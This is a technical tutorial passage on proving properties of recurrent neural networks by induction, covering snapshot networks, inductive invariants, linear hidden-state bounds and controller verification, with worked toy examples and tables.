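# Proving properties of recurrent neural networks by induction: time-dependent hidden-state bounds and k-induction

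## Recurrent networks, verification queries and proof by induction

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds some of its own values back into the next step. Engineers use RNNs for speech and speaker recognition, for translation, and as controllers that choose each action based on everything observed so far. Verifying an RNN means proving that its outputs meet a stated requirement for every input sequence of a given kind, whereas testing covers only the sequences tried. Verification is hard for long sequences. A recording may run to hundreds of steps and a controller may run indefinitely, and a proof about the first five steps does not cover the sixth. Proof by induction addresses this by showing that some condition on the network's internal values holds at the start and that no single step can break it, which together imply that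 the condition holds at every step.

### The recurrent layer

At step t a recurrent layer receives an input vector x_t and computes

h_t = ReLU(W x_t + H h_(t-1) + b), with h_0 = 0.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), applied to each component separately. W holds the weights on the current input, H holds the weights on the previous hidden values, and b is a vector of constants. Training sets all three, and they stay the same at every time step. The hidden state h_t is the vector of values that the network carries forward. Layers without recurrence then turn h_t into an output y_t, such as one score for each possible speaker.

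The stored value m_t = h_(t-1) is what step t reads from the previous step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, call what holds this value a memory unit and start it at zero, so m_1 = 0. m_t is the hidden state before the layer processes x_t, and h_t is the hidden state afterwards. Because H is a full square matrix, the stored value of one neuron can affect every neuron in the layer.

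Jacoby and colleagues also supply a toy network small enough to run by hand. It has one hidden neuron, its output simply copies the hidden value, and its rule is

h_t = ReLU(h_(t-1) + x_t).

This is a running total that cannot fall below zero. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, -1 and -3 it behaves as follows.

| Step t | Input x_t | Stored value m_t | Hidden value h_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
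| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | -1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | -3 | 1 | 0 |

At step 4 the sum is -2, and ReLU sets it to 0. The input -1 produces the output 1 in this sequence, but it would have produced 0 had it come first. So any claim about what a step does must take its stored value into account.

### Queries and their answers

Proving that a neural network is correct requires a specification of correct behavior, which is hard to write. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that specifying exactly which pictures show a dog is enormously difficult, and that such a specification would probably make the network unnecessary. Narrower properties are easier to specify, such as robustness (a small change to the input should not change the classification) or fairness (for example, a loan decision should not depend on gender). Verifiers for ReLU networks usually accept such properties expressed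 as linear inequalities over inputs and outputs.

A verification query for a feed-forward network N, meaning one without recurrence, consists of N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q on the output. The verifier checks whether some input x satisfies P while N(x) satisfies Q. The user sets Q to the negation of the desired property, so any such x violates the property. The verifier returns SAT with a violating assignment if one exists, and otherwise returns UNSAT, which means the property holds. For an RNN, the query also needs a horizon T, the largest number of steps for which the property is to hold.

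One query for the toy network is whether the output can reach 16 within T = 5 steps when every input lies between -3 and 3. The total grows by at most 3 per step, so it is at most 15 after five steps and the query is UNSAT. With a threshold of 15, the query is SAT, and five inputs of 3 are a violation. Robustness can be checked with the same kind of query, which is whether a wrong speaker's score can match or beat the right one's when each input differs from a fixed recording by at most 0.01.

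"The output never reaches 16" is a safety property. It requires that something bad never happens, so a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the hidden value, once positive, eventually returns to 0. This is false for the toy network, since an endless supply of 1s keeps the total climbing. But no finite run refutes it, because a large negative input might always come next. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, express both kinds of property with the linear temporal logic operators "always" and "eventually". Replacing "eventually" with "within k steps" leaves a finite list of alternatives, so an algorithm can always decide whether the property holds for systems that linear constraints can define. Without a deadline, no algorithm can decide every case.

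A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always settles the question. Hosseini and colleagues use a small RNN to show that their fast method is sound but incomplete. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and it computes y_1 = ReLU(-x_1 + x_2), y_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and a recurrent output z that adds y_1 - y_2 to its previous value and applies ReLU. The method passes intervals forward through the network. It finds that y_1 lies in [0, 1] and y_2 in [0, 2], concludes that z can grow by as much as 1 at each step, and so bounds z by 1, then 2, then 3. It therefore proves z ≤ 2 at step 2 but returns "unknown" at step 3. z actually stays at 0 because y_1 never exceeds y_2, but the intervals discard this relationship, and the gap between the bound and the true value grows with every step. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, when Lin and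 Hong, in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, observed that such errors pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate. They split only selected steps into cases because splitting every step takes too much computation on long sequences.

### Unrolling and its cost

An exact method is available if one gives up the recurrence. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, were the first to verify RNNs, and they did it by unrolling: copy the network once per time step and wire the hidden values of each copy into the next. Three steps of the toy network become

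h_3 = ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(x_1) + x_2) + x_3),

which is an ordinary feed-forward network with three inputs. They proved that the unrolled network and the RNN give the same output on every sequence of the chosen length. Their tool, RNSVerify, translates the result into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record whether each ReLU is passing its input on or returning 0. The procedure is sound and complete, but only up to the number of steps chosen in advance.

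They tested it on an RNN with 16 hidden units trained to balance a pendulum, asking whether the pendulum could be more than a small angle to the left of vertical after n steps. They compared two ways of handling the inputs. "Input on start" multiplies every input by its weights at the start and carries the products forward, while "input on demand" carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each one by its weights at its own step.

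| Steps | Constraints, input on start | Constraints, input on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 336 |
| 4 | 3,101 | 1,971 |
| 8 | 13,881 | 6,181 |

Even with the better wiring, eight times as many steps requires 18 times as many constraints. Constraints grow faster than steps because the agent acts at every step, and the encoding adds a new unrolling for each action, one step longer than the last. Solving times were erratic. For the widest angle, input on start took 0.056 seconds at one step and 693 seconds at eight, while input on demand took 32 seconds at seven steps and under one second at eight. Solving time therefore depends on more than size, but size does eventually matter. On a small speaker-recognition network with T = 180, Jacoby and colleagues stopped RNSVerify after 24 hours without an answer.

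Hosseini and colleagues make unrolling more efficient by reusing the constraints of earlier steps, so that the number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Even with encodings of this kind, every horizon needs its own proof. The toy network stays below 16 for five steps and reaches 18 on the sixth, so a proof for T = 5 does not extend to T = 6. If a property holds forever, proving it by unrolling would take an endless series of proofs, each larger than the last.

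### How hard is one query?

Each ReLU has two modes: active, where it passes its input on, and inactive, where it returns 0. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is linear, and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Choosing the modes is difficult because n ReLUs have 2^n combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observed in *Reluplex* that naive case-splitting runs into that number in practice. Their solver postpones the splits and can often ignore many of the ReLUs.

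The same work stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that a SAT answer always has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that every other problem with such certificates translates efficiently into this one. The claim was right, but the proof had gaps. It used the violating input as the certificate without showing that one of manageable size always exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof by using the list of ReLU modes as the certificate instead. It also showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, but becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The last result explains why unrolling makes verification harder, since each extra time step adds another full set of ReLUs.

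Jacoby and colleagues go further and take NP-completeness to mean that the worst case takes exponential time, which doesn't follow, because a polynomial-time algorithm exists if P equals NP. Whether P equals NP is still open, and the many AI-generated results in mathematics in early October 2026 brought an answer no closer, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026). People who wanted a firmer basis for "exponential" used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. That hypothesis has since been refuted. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 whose exponent grows slightly more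 slowly than n.

None of this makes verifiers faster. The algorithm handles formulas with clauses of bounded length, and Fortnow points out that it gives no new result for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A ReLU query would need a similar translation that didn't add too many variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so the practical way to make a query easier is still to make it smaller.

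### Induction over states

Induction keeps the query at the size of one step, as a loop with a single variable can show. Suppose c starts at 0 and each pass of the loop replaces it with 10 - c, so that c alternates between 0 and 10. The requirement is that c never exceeds 12.

The condition 0 ≤ c ≤ 10 holds at the start. If it holds before a pass, then 10 - c also lies between 0 and 10, so it holds after the pass. Checking the start and a single pass therefore proves that the condition holds after any number of passes, and since 10 is less than 12, the requirement is always met.

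An inductive invariant is a condition that holds in every initial state and continues to hold after any step from a state that satisfies it. Proving a safety property requires an inductive invariant that no bad state satisfies. Three questions about a candidate are easy to confuse but can have different answers: whether it holds in every state the loop reaches, whether it is inductive, and whether it is strong enough to imply the requirement.

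| Candidate | True? | Inductive? | Implies c ≤ 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ c ≤ 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| c ≤ 12 | yes | no: -5 steps to 15 | yes |
| -20 ≤ c ≤ 30 | yes | yes | no |
| 0 ≤ c ≤ 9 | no: c is 10 after one pass | no | yes |

An inductive condition is always true, because it holds at the start and every step preserves it. The converse is false. The requirement to be proved, c ≤ 12, is true in every state the loop reaches, but it is not inductive, because the state c = -5 satisfies it and steps to 15. The loop never reaches -5, but the induction step covers every state that satisfies the candidate condition, reachable or not. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction, and it shows that the proof fails without showing that the property is false.

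Jacoby and colleagues call a candidate "too strong" when it fails the induction step and "too weak" when it is inductive but does not imply the property. For their purpose, which is to adjust a single number up or down, the labels are serviceable. As general advice the first can mislead. No weaker ceiling on c would rescue c ≤ 12, since a sufficiently negative c steps over any ceiling at all. What rescues it is a *stronger* condition, with c ≥ -2 added: that rules out -5 and every other state that steps above 12, and a pass maps the range from -2 to 12 onto itself. (k-induction, which assumes the candidate for several consecutive steps, would also work here.)

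For an RNN, the state is the hidden state together with the step number. Each state now has many successors, one for every permitted input, and the invariant must hold in all of them. Some invariants are easy to find. For example, h_t ≥ 0 holds in the toy network at every length because ReLU never returns a negative number. It is harder to find an invariant that proves the bound of 15 over five steps. The candidate "h_t ≤ 15 whenever t ≤ 5" is true but not inductive. A hidden value of 14 after step 2 satisfies it, but an input of 3 then gives 17 after step 3. The network cannot reach 14 by step 2, when its hidden value is at most 6, but the candidate does not exclude that state.

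The missing information is how large the total can be by a given step, which the bound h_t ≤ 3t supplies. For the stored value, this means m_t ≤ 3(t-1), which holds at t = 1 because m_1 = 0. Each step adds at most 3 to the total and raises the bound by 3, so the bound continues to hold, and at t = 5 the bound on the total is exactly 15. With one neuron, this proof takes a line of arithmetic, but a trained layer with many interacting neurons needs a verifier. The snapshot network turns the stored values into ordinary inputs, so a feed-forward verifier can check the induction step.

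## Replacing the recurrence with a one-step feed-forward query

A feed-forward verifier cannot process a network whose values loop back into it. Jacoby and colleagues cut the loop and keep a single step at an unspecified time t. They call the result the snapshot network and build it and its query as follows.

1. Add an input neuron t, which stands for the time step.
2. Replace each stored value with an ordinary input neuron m that keeps the stored value's weights into the layer.
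3. Constrain the inputs with the original condition on x, the range 1 ≤ t ≤ T, and the candidate invariant, which bounds each m in terms of t.
4. Keep the output property unchanged.

The neuron t lets constraints depend on the time and has no effect on any other neuron. The candidate invariant stands in for all the inputs the network has received so far. Without it, the verifier could set m to 1,000 at step 1, and almost any output would be possible.

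The network grows by exactly one neuron, because each m replaces a stored value and only t is added. The horizon T appears only as a number in a constraint, so it doesn't affect the network's size. Unrolling the toy network to T = 20 produces 20 ReLUs, but its snapshot network has one ReLU for any T. If an RNN has several recurrent layers, some of the m neurons feed directly into deep layers, and Jacoby and colleagues relax the usual layer-by-layer definition of a feed-forward network to allow this.

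### The step check and the property check

Let P(x, t) be the condition on the input and I(m, t) the candidate invariant. The snapshot network computes a new hidden value h and an output y from x and m. An inductive proof uses two queries, both on this network.

| | Step check | Property check |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the input | P(x, t) | P(x, t) |
| Condition on the stored values | I(m, t) | I(m, t) |
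| Range of t | 1 to T-1 | 1 to T |
| SAT if | h can break the invariant at t+1 | y can violate the property |

The step check uses only one copy of the network, because the stored value at step t+1 is the hidden value from step t. The invariant for the next step is the same formula with h in place of m and t+1 in place of t. The base case, I(0, 1), can be checked without a verifier. A linear-in-time bound m_t ≤ α(t-1) becomes 0 ≤ 0 at t = 1 for any slope α.

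When a layer has several neurons, I is a list of bounds, usually an upper and a lower one for each neuron, and it fails at t+1 if any bound fails. The user can run one query per bound, or 16 queries for a layer of eight neurons. Each query assumes all 16 bounds at time t, since every stored value can influence every neuron. No bound is proved until all 16 queries return UNSAT, because a failed bound removes an assumption that the other proofs used.

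To look for a violation, the step check compares a hidden neuron with the input t, whereas the usual query format puts one condition on the inputs and a separate one on the outputs. Marabou, which Jacoby and colleagues used in their experiments, supports such comparisons. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes interfaces that accept arbitrary linear constraints over a query's variables, and a core procedure that is sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints. Marabou can also produce a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate checker then confirms, although only some of the tool's features support this. Certificates are useful here because the induction depends on UNSAT answers. The shared query language for verifiers, described in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), now also lets a query name hidden values and constrain them alongside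 inputs and outputs.

Other verifiers need the query in a different form. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that proves a function is positive on a box, a region where each input has its own fixed interval. The constraint 0 ≤ m ≤ 3(t-1) makes the range of m depend on t, so the permitted pairs form a triangle. Substituting m = 3(t-1)r, with r between 0 and 1, makes the region a box in t and r. The substitution introduces a product of two inputs, but the tool handles general nonlinear functions. It can also return "unknown", which, like SAT, leaves the inductive step unproved.

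### Why two UNSAT answers are enough

Jacoby and colleagues state as a lemma that if I is an invariant and the property check is UNSAT, then the original query about the RNN is also UNSAT. They omit the proof, which is short.

Induction on t shows that I(m_t, t) holds at every step of any run of at most T steps whose inputs satisfy P. At t = 1 the stored value is 0, and the base case gives I(0, 1). If the invariant held at some step t before the last but failed at t+1, then x_t, m_t and t would together satisfy the step check, because m_(t+1) = h_t. The verifier found no such assignment, so the invariant also holds at t+1.

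Suppose a run violated the property at some step t. Then x_t, m_t and t would satisfy P and I, and t would lie in the permitted time range. The snapshot network would compute the same output y_t from these values as the RNN, so they would satisfy the property check. But the check is UNSAT, so no run violates the property.

The argument uses T only to limit the range of t. If both queries remain UNSAT for all t ≥ 1, the property holds at every length.

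### The toy network in full

An example is the earlier claim that the toy network's output, ReLU(m_t + x_t), stays below 16 for five steps when its inputs are in [-3, 3]. The candidate invariant is m_t ≤ 3(t-1).

At step t+1 the bound is 3((t+1)-1) = 3t, so the step check is a search for numbers x, m and t that satisfy

-3 ≤ x ≤ 3, t ≥ 1, m ≤ 3(t-1), ReLU(m + x) > 3t.

The sum m + x is at most 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t. ReLU returns either this sum or 0, and 0 is also below 3t because t ≥ 1. No values violate the bound, so the query is UNSAT. The argument places no upper limit on t, so the bound holds at every time step.

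The property check is a search for x, m and t that satisfy

-3 ≤ x ≤ 3, 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, m ≤ 3(t-1), ReLU(m + x) ≥ 16.

The stored value is at most 3 × 4 = 12, and adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 15, so this query is also UNSAT, which proves the claim. Setting T = 6 changes one number in the property check and leaves the step check unchanged. The property check is then SAT, and the satisfying assignment, t = 6, m = 15 and x = 3, is a real violation.

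Jacoby and colleagues leave the constraint t ≥ 1 out of their step check for this network. As printed, with t free to be any real number, the query is SAT. For example, at t = -1 the bound permits m = -6, and an input of 0 then gives h = 0, which is greater than 3t = -3. The omission does not harm the method, and adding either t ≥ 1 or the lower bound m ≥ 0 fixes the query. The lower bound works because 0 ≤ m ≤ 3(t-1) is impossible when t is below 1.

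### What a SAT answer leaves open

Suppose the user had guessed m_t ≤ 4(t-1). This bound passes the step check, because 4(t-1) + 3 is less than 4t. But the property check for T = 5 is SAT, for instance with t = 5, m = 16 and x = 0. The toy network can store at most 12 at step 5, so the property holds even though the check failed. With slope 3 and T = 6 the verifier also returned SAT, but there the property was false, so a SAT result alone does not show whether the property is false or the bound is too loose.

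A SAT result from the step check is even less informative, because the check tests the guessed bound and not the property directly. The bound m_t ≤ 2(t-1) is false because an input of 3 at t = 1 gives h = 3, which is above 2, yet the output still stays below 16 for five steps. In other cases the bound is true in every run and fails the step check only from a state that no run reaches, as with the ceiling of 15 in the previous section.

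Unreachable states are hard to exclude when a layer has many neurons. The invariant gives each stored value its own interval, so it permits every combination of values within those intervals. If two neurons can each reach 5 but never at the same step, the intervals still allow both to be 5 at once. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "spurious hidden states" for combinations of hidden values that no real history of an agent's interactions can produce.

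Checking whether a SAT assignment is real requires searching for t-1 inputs that lead to its stored values, which is the unrolling problem again. An assignment to the property check with t = 1 and m = 0 needs no such search, because it begins in the true starting state and is therefore a violation after one step. In all other cases, the usual response is to try a different bound.

### Time as a real number

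The time step t is always a whole number, but the snapshot network treats it as a real number because feed-forward verifiers work with real inputs. This is safe because every whole number is also a real number, so a query that is UNSAT for all real t in the range is UNSAT for the steps that actually occur.

Allowing fractional values of t can cause false alarms, though. Suppose every input to the toy network is exactly 3, so that the outputs are 3, 6, 9 and so on, and the claim is that the output never lies between 7 and 8. The exact invariant m_t = 3(t-1) passes the step check, but the property check still returns SAT, with t = 2.5, m = 4.5 and an output of 7.5. This counterexample is spurious because t must be a whole number. It can be ruled out by running a separate query for each whole t, or by using a MILP solver and declaring t an integer variable.

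The slope α has to be a fixed number before the verifier starts. With α = 3, the constraint m ≤ 3(t-1) is linear in m and t. Jacoby and colleagues say they chose this template mainly because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear constraints. If α were also unknown, the constraint would contain the product of α and t and would no longer be linear. A separate search therefore finds the slope, and the verifier only tests it.

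Real arithmetic also differs from what a computer does when it runs the network. Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers treat networks as functions on the real numbers and are therefore unsound for the floating-point networks that people deploy. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query must permit this treatment explicitly by giving its variables the type "real". The difference deserves more attention in an RNN than in a feed-forward network because rounding errors in the hidden state carry over to the next step. A slightly larger slope in the bound leaves room for them. With m_t ≤ 3.01(t-1), one step gives at most 3.01t - 0.01, so the bound holds despite a rounding error of up to 0.01 per step. At T = 5 it keeps the output at or below 15.04 in exact arithmetic.

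### Conditions that depend on time

In the simplest specifications, which Jacoby and colleagues call time-agnostic, the same condition applies to the input at every step, and a violation at any step counts. Many time-dependent conditions can also be expressed, because the snapshot network takes t as an input.

| Condition | How to put it in the query |
|---|---|
| Inputs satisfy 4t ≤ x_t ≤ 5t | Copy it unchanged, since it is linear in t |
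| Output stays below 3t + 1 | Make the violation y ≥ 3t + 1 |
| Output is below 16 at step 5 | Add t = 5 to the property check |
| The larger of two inputs a and b is at least 5t | Add a ReLU neuron, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a - b) |
| Inputs satisfy x_t ≤ √t | Replace it with x_t ≤ (t+1)/2, which permits every such input |

The toy network satisfies the second condition in the table at every length. Its output is at most 3t, so the property check is UNSAT with no upper limit on t. However, a problem can fit the format without having a suitable bound. If the inputs are between 4t and 5t, the toy network's total grows with the square of t, so no linear bound holds for all t.

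In their speaker-recognition experiments, Jacoby and colleagues compared the speakers' scores only at the final step, which amounts to setting t = T. That constraint belongs only in the property check. If it were added to the step check, that check would prove only that the invariant is preserved at step T, and the induction would lack the earlier steps starting from step 1.

Both queries include the input conditions. A requirement such as x_7 ≥ 10 applies only when t = 7, so it can be written as "t ≤ 6, or t ≥ 8, or x ≥ 10" if the verifier accepts disjunctions, as VNN-LIB 2.0 does. Omitting such a requirement is also sound, because the proof then covers more input sequences than necessary.

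If a condition is not piecewise-linear, its replacement must permit every input that the original permits and count every real violation as a violation. For example, (t+1)/2 can replace √t as an upper bound on an input because it is never smaller than √t.

A one-step query cannot directly express conditions that link different steps. For example, "consecutive inputs differ by at most 1" involves two inputs, but a snapshot contains only one. Encoding this condition would require adding a stored value for the previous input and finding an invariant for that value too.

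### Splitting the step check for a controller

A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, unlike those of the networks considered so far. The controller reads the state of its environment and chooses an action, which changes the state it reads next. One inductive step must therefore cover the network and the environment together. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, found this combined check infeasible with the tools they tried. General-purpose logic solvers scaled poorly to the size of the network, and neural network verifiers could not represent the environment.

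They address this with an intermediate condition, called the bridge, that splits the check in two. Let s be the environment's state, a the action and s' the next state.

- If I(s) holds and the network chooses a in state s, then Bridge(s, a) holds.
- If Bridge(s, a) holds and the environment moves from s to s' under a, then I(s') holds.

Chaining the two implications gives the full induction step, so the split is sound. It is also complete, because the bridge can always be I(s) conjoined with an exact description of the network. A useful bridge has to be simpler than that, because the exact description puts the whole network back into the environment's half and makes the check no easier.

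The bridge sometimes has to relate the action to the state, because a condition on the action alone can be too weak. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter s that starts at 0 and should stay between 0 and 3. A negative action adds 1 to the counter and any other action resets it to 0. The controller outputs the action a = -1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and a = 1 when s is 3. The most precise condition on the action alone is "a is -1 or 1", which allows a = -1 when s = 3 and so lets the counter reach 4. The bridge therefore has to specify which action goes with which state: either s is between 0 and 2 and a = -1, or s = 3 and a = 1.

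Their algorithm builds such bridges automatically. It starts with the whole candidate invariant as one piece and uses a neural network verifier to compute a range that contains every action the controller can take in that piece. The logic solver Z3 then tests whether all those actions keep the next state inside the invariant. If they do, the piece and its range of actions become part of the bridge. If every combination of state and action leads outside, the candidate is not inductive and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it cuts the piece into smaller ones, which have tighter ranges, and repeats the test on each. In principle the cutting can go on forever, but it ended in all their experiments.

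In those experiments an object moves through a two-dimensional maze. The controller outputs a and b, and the position changes from (x, y) to (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). In a noisy version, a factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. The candidate invariant is the rectangle 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95, just inside the safe region. Each cut halves a rectangle in both directions, making four smaller ones. The smallest controller in the noise-free maze needed 12 cuts, and therefore 1 + 4 × 12 = 49 calls to the neural network verifier.

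All the controllers were two-layer feed-forward ReLU networks without memory, in nine sizes from 2 × 32 to 2 × 1024 neurons. The algorithm proved the candidate inductive in every case except the 2 × 128 controller in the noise-free maze, where it proved that the candidate was not inductive. A controller can still be safe when the candidate is not inductive, and NNV, a tool that computes which states a system can reach, verified this one as safe for 50 steps.

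One reason for splitting has since weakened. Zhou and Tripakis reported that verifiers did not typically support adding a network's input to its output, which the maze's update rule requires. Li and colleagues now give the verifier a function of this form, x + 0.1·N(x), as a single computation. The noise factor could be another input, ranging from 0.5 to 1. It is still unclear whether a single query would outperform the split, because Zhou and Tripakis compared their method with Z3 working on the whole formula.

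For a recurrent controller, the invariant must also cover the memory. Hosseini and colleagues define it as a set of pairs, each an environment state and a hidden state, that contains every initial pair and that no step can leave. The bridge argument carries over if the bridge also includes the new hidden values, since the second half of the check must show that the next pair lies in the set. Cutting is a bigger obstacle. Halving a piece in every direction gives four pieces in the maze, but 2^18, or 262,144, with two position variables and 16 hidden values, so a recurrent controller would need a more selective way to cut.

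## Bounds on hidden neurons that grow linearly with time

No algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every system, so Jacoby and colleagues limit the candidates for each hidden neuron to one template:

α_l(t-1) ≤ m_t ≤ α_u(t-1).

Only the two slopes remain to be found. If the toy network's inputs lie between 1 and 3, for example, its total grows by at least 1 and at most 3 per step, so the slopes are 1 and 3. The template is useful because most verifiers can handle it and each bound depends on a single number, which a simple search can raise or lower.

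The factor is t-1 because the stored value is 0 at step 1, so both bounds are exact at that step. The search algorithms that Jacoby and colleagues print use αt instead. For the toy network with inputs between -3 and 3, this bound still needs a slope of 3, but it allows a stored value of 15 at step 5, where the true maximum is 12. An input of 1 then gives an output of 16, so the property check returns SAT and fails to prove that the output stays below 16.

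Program analysis used bounds of this kind before RNN verification did. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* analyses a loop in which a counter i starts at 1, a variable a starts at 0, and each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The analysis finds 1-i ≤ a ≤ i-1, which is the template with slopes -1 and 1. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* describes a similar method for C programs that count external events. Plain intervals produced many false overflow warnings, so the analyser also tracks the difference between each variable and a hidden clock, since these counters rise at most once per clock cycle. The slope has a fixed size of 1 in both cases, whereas the right slope for a neuron depends on its trained weights.

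### When one neuron's bound is inductive

Take a single neuron h_t = ReLU(w h_(t-1) + x_t) with w ≥ 0 and inputs between -c and c. A little algebra shows in advance which slopes pass the step check. ReLU supplies the lower bound of 0. If m_t ≤ α(t-1), the largest possible sum is wα(t-1) + c, and the bound for the next step is αt. The step check is therefore UNSAT exactly when wα(t-1) + c ≤ αt, which rearranges to

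c ≤ α(1 + (1-w)(t-1)).

At t = 1, this requires α to be at least c, because the first input alone can raise the neuron to c. The behavior at later steps depends on w. The following cases all use c = 3.

With w = 0.5, the neuron keeps half of its old value. The factor in brackets grows with t, so the condition is strictest at the first step, and α = 3 satisfies it at every step. The proof is valid for all lengths, but the bound is loose. It allows 300 at step 100, while the neuron never exceeds 6, since half of a number below 6, plus 3, is still below 6. The first step rules out a smaller slope. Jacoby and colleagues noticed the same effect in trained networks, where the bounds kept rising with t but the neurons' values mostly did not, and verification succeeded less often at longer horizons. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement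 Learning* likewise describes the results of invariant inference as often conservative.

With w = 1, the neuron is the toy network. The factor is 1 at every step, α = 3 passes, and the bound is exact because an input sequence of all 3s reaches it.

With w = 1.1, the neuron amplifies its old value, and the factor shrinks by 0.1 per step. The factor is 0.5 at t = 6, where the slope must be at least 6, and 0 at t = 11, where no slope is large enough. The step check runs only up to t = T-1, which gives the smallest slopes below. The last column uses the largest value the neuron can reach after n steps, 30(1.1^n - 1).

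| Horizon T | Smallest inductive slope | Smallest true slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | about 3.7 |
| 11 | 30 | about 4.8 |
| 12 | none | about 5.1 |
| 20 | none | about 8.1 |

So a slope of 6 is slightly larger than needed at T = 6. A tool that also ran the step check at t = T would need a slope of at least 6 at T = 6 and would find no valid slope for T ≥ 11.

True linear bounds exist for every finite horizon, but from T = 12 onward none of them is inductive. At t = 11 the bound permits a stored value of 10α. One step turns this into 11α + 3, which exceeds the new limit of 11α for every α. With α = 5.1, the stored value is 51, which is unreachable because the neuron can hold at most 47.8 at that step. Raising the slope doesn't help, because it also raises the unreachable value that breaks the induction.

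*Abstractions of Sequences, Functions and Operators* (Rustenholz, Lopez-Garcia and Hermenegildo, 2025) states the general principle for sequences defined by a recurrence. It assumes that the recurrence has a single solution and is monotone, meaning that larger earlier values never lead to smaller later ones. If applying the recurrence to a candidate bound gives a function no larger than the candidate, then the candidate is an upper bound. The hard problem of bounding an unknown solution is thus reduced to comparing two known functions. The test can still reject a true bound, such as the slope of 5.1 at T = 12.

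### Several neurons in one layer

For a layer with several neurons, suppose every lower bound is 0, and let α be the list of upper slopes. Let c_i be the most that the current input and the constant b can add to neuron i, or 0 if that amount is negative. The sum for a neuron is largest when every stored value with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every stored value with a negative weight is 0. Write H⁺ for the matrix H with its negative weights replaced by 0. The step check is then UNSAT exactly when, for every neuron,

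(H⁺α)(t-1) + c ≤ αt.

Both sides are straight lines in t, so an inequality that holds at two values of t also holds everywhere between them. For a fixed horizon it is enough to check t = 1 and t = T-1. For all lengths, the condition becomes

c ≤ α and H⁺α ≤ α.

The first inequality is the case t = 1. The second compares the slopes of the two lines, which determine which line is higher when t is large. This also simplifies the search for slopes. Jacoby and colleagues encode every step up to T in a MILP and suggest encoding only some of them if the MILP becomes too hard to solve. For a single recurrent layer that reads the inputs directly, with lower bounds of 0, encoding two steps is always enough.

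When some lower slopes are positive, negative weights can help tighten the upper bounds. A neuron whose value is guaranteed to be at least α_l(t-1) subtracts at least α_l(t-1) times the weight's magnitude from the input of each neuron it inhibits.

Whether suitable slopes exist depends on the spectral radius of H⁺, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which determines how fast vectors grow when repeatedly multiplied by the matrix. For a single neuron, it is w. *Nonlinear left and right eigenvectors for max-preserving maps* (2016) cites the fact that if a matrix A has no negative entries and a spectral radius below 1, some vector r of positive numbers satisfies Ar < r in every component. With A = H⁺, multiplying r by a large enough number gives slopes that satisfy both inequalities, so the bounds can be proved for all lengths. If the spectral radius is above 1 and every c_i is positive,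 no such slopes exist.

A fixed horizon relaxes this only slightly. Dividing the condition at t = T-1 by T-1 and applying the same fact shows that slopes exist whenever the spectral radius is below (T-1)/(T-2). This limit is 1.11 at T = 11, 1.10 at T = 12, and about 1.01 at T = 100. The neuron with w = 1.1 therefore fails at T = 12.

Jacoby and colleagues give an example with two neurons, here called A and B:

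h_A = ReLU(m_A + m_B - x), h_B = ReLU(-m_A + m_B + 2x).

The inputs lie between -3 and 3, and the sum of the two neurons should stay below 90 for three steps. B's slope must satisfy α_B ≥ 6, and A's must satisfy α_A ≥ 3 + α_B(t-1), so increasing B's slope forces an increase in A's. The chosen slopes are 21 for A and 6 for B, and 21 is what the condition requires at t = 4. A three-step proof needs the step check only up to t = 2, where slopes of 9 and 6 are enough and bound the sum by 51. Checking steps beyond the horizon can therefore force looser bounds on the steps that matter.

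No slopes work for this network at all lengths, because the requirement on A keeps growing, even though A does have a linear bound at all lengths. B rises by at most 6 per step, and if its stored value is 9 or more, the next value of A is at least 6, which cancels any further rise. B can rise once more while this happens, so it always stays below 21, and A grows by less than 24 per step. This argument depends on the weight -1, which the template replaces with 0. Ruling out a high B together with a zero A requires a constraint that relates the neurons to each other.

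### Two stacked accumulators

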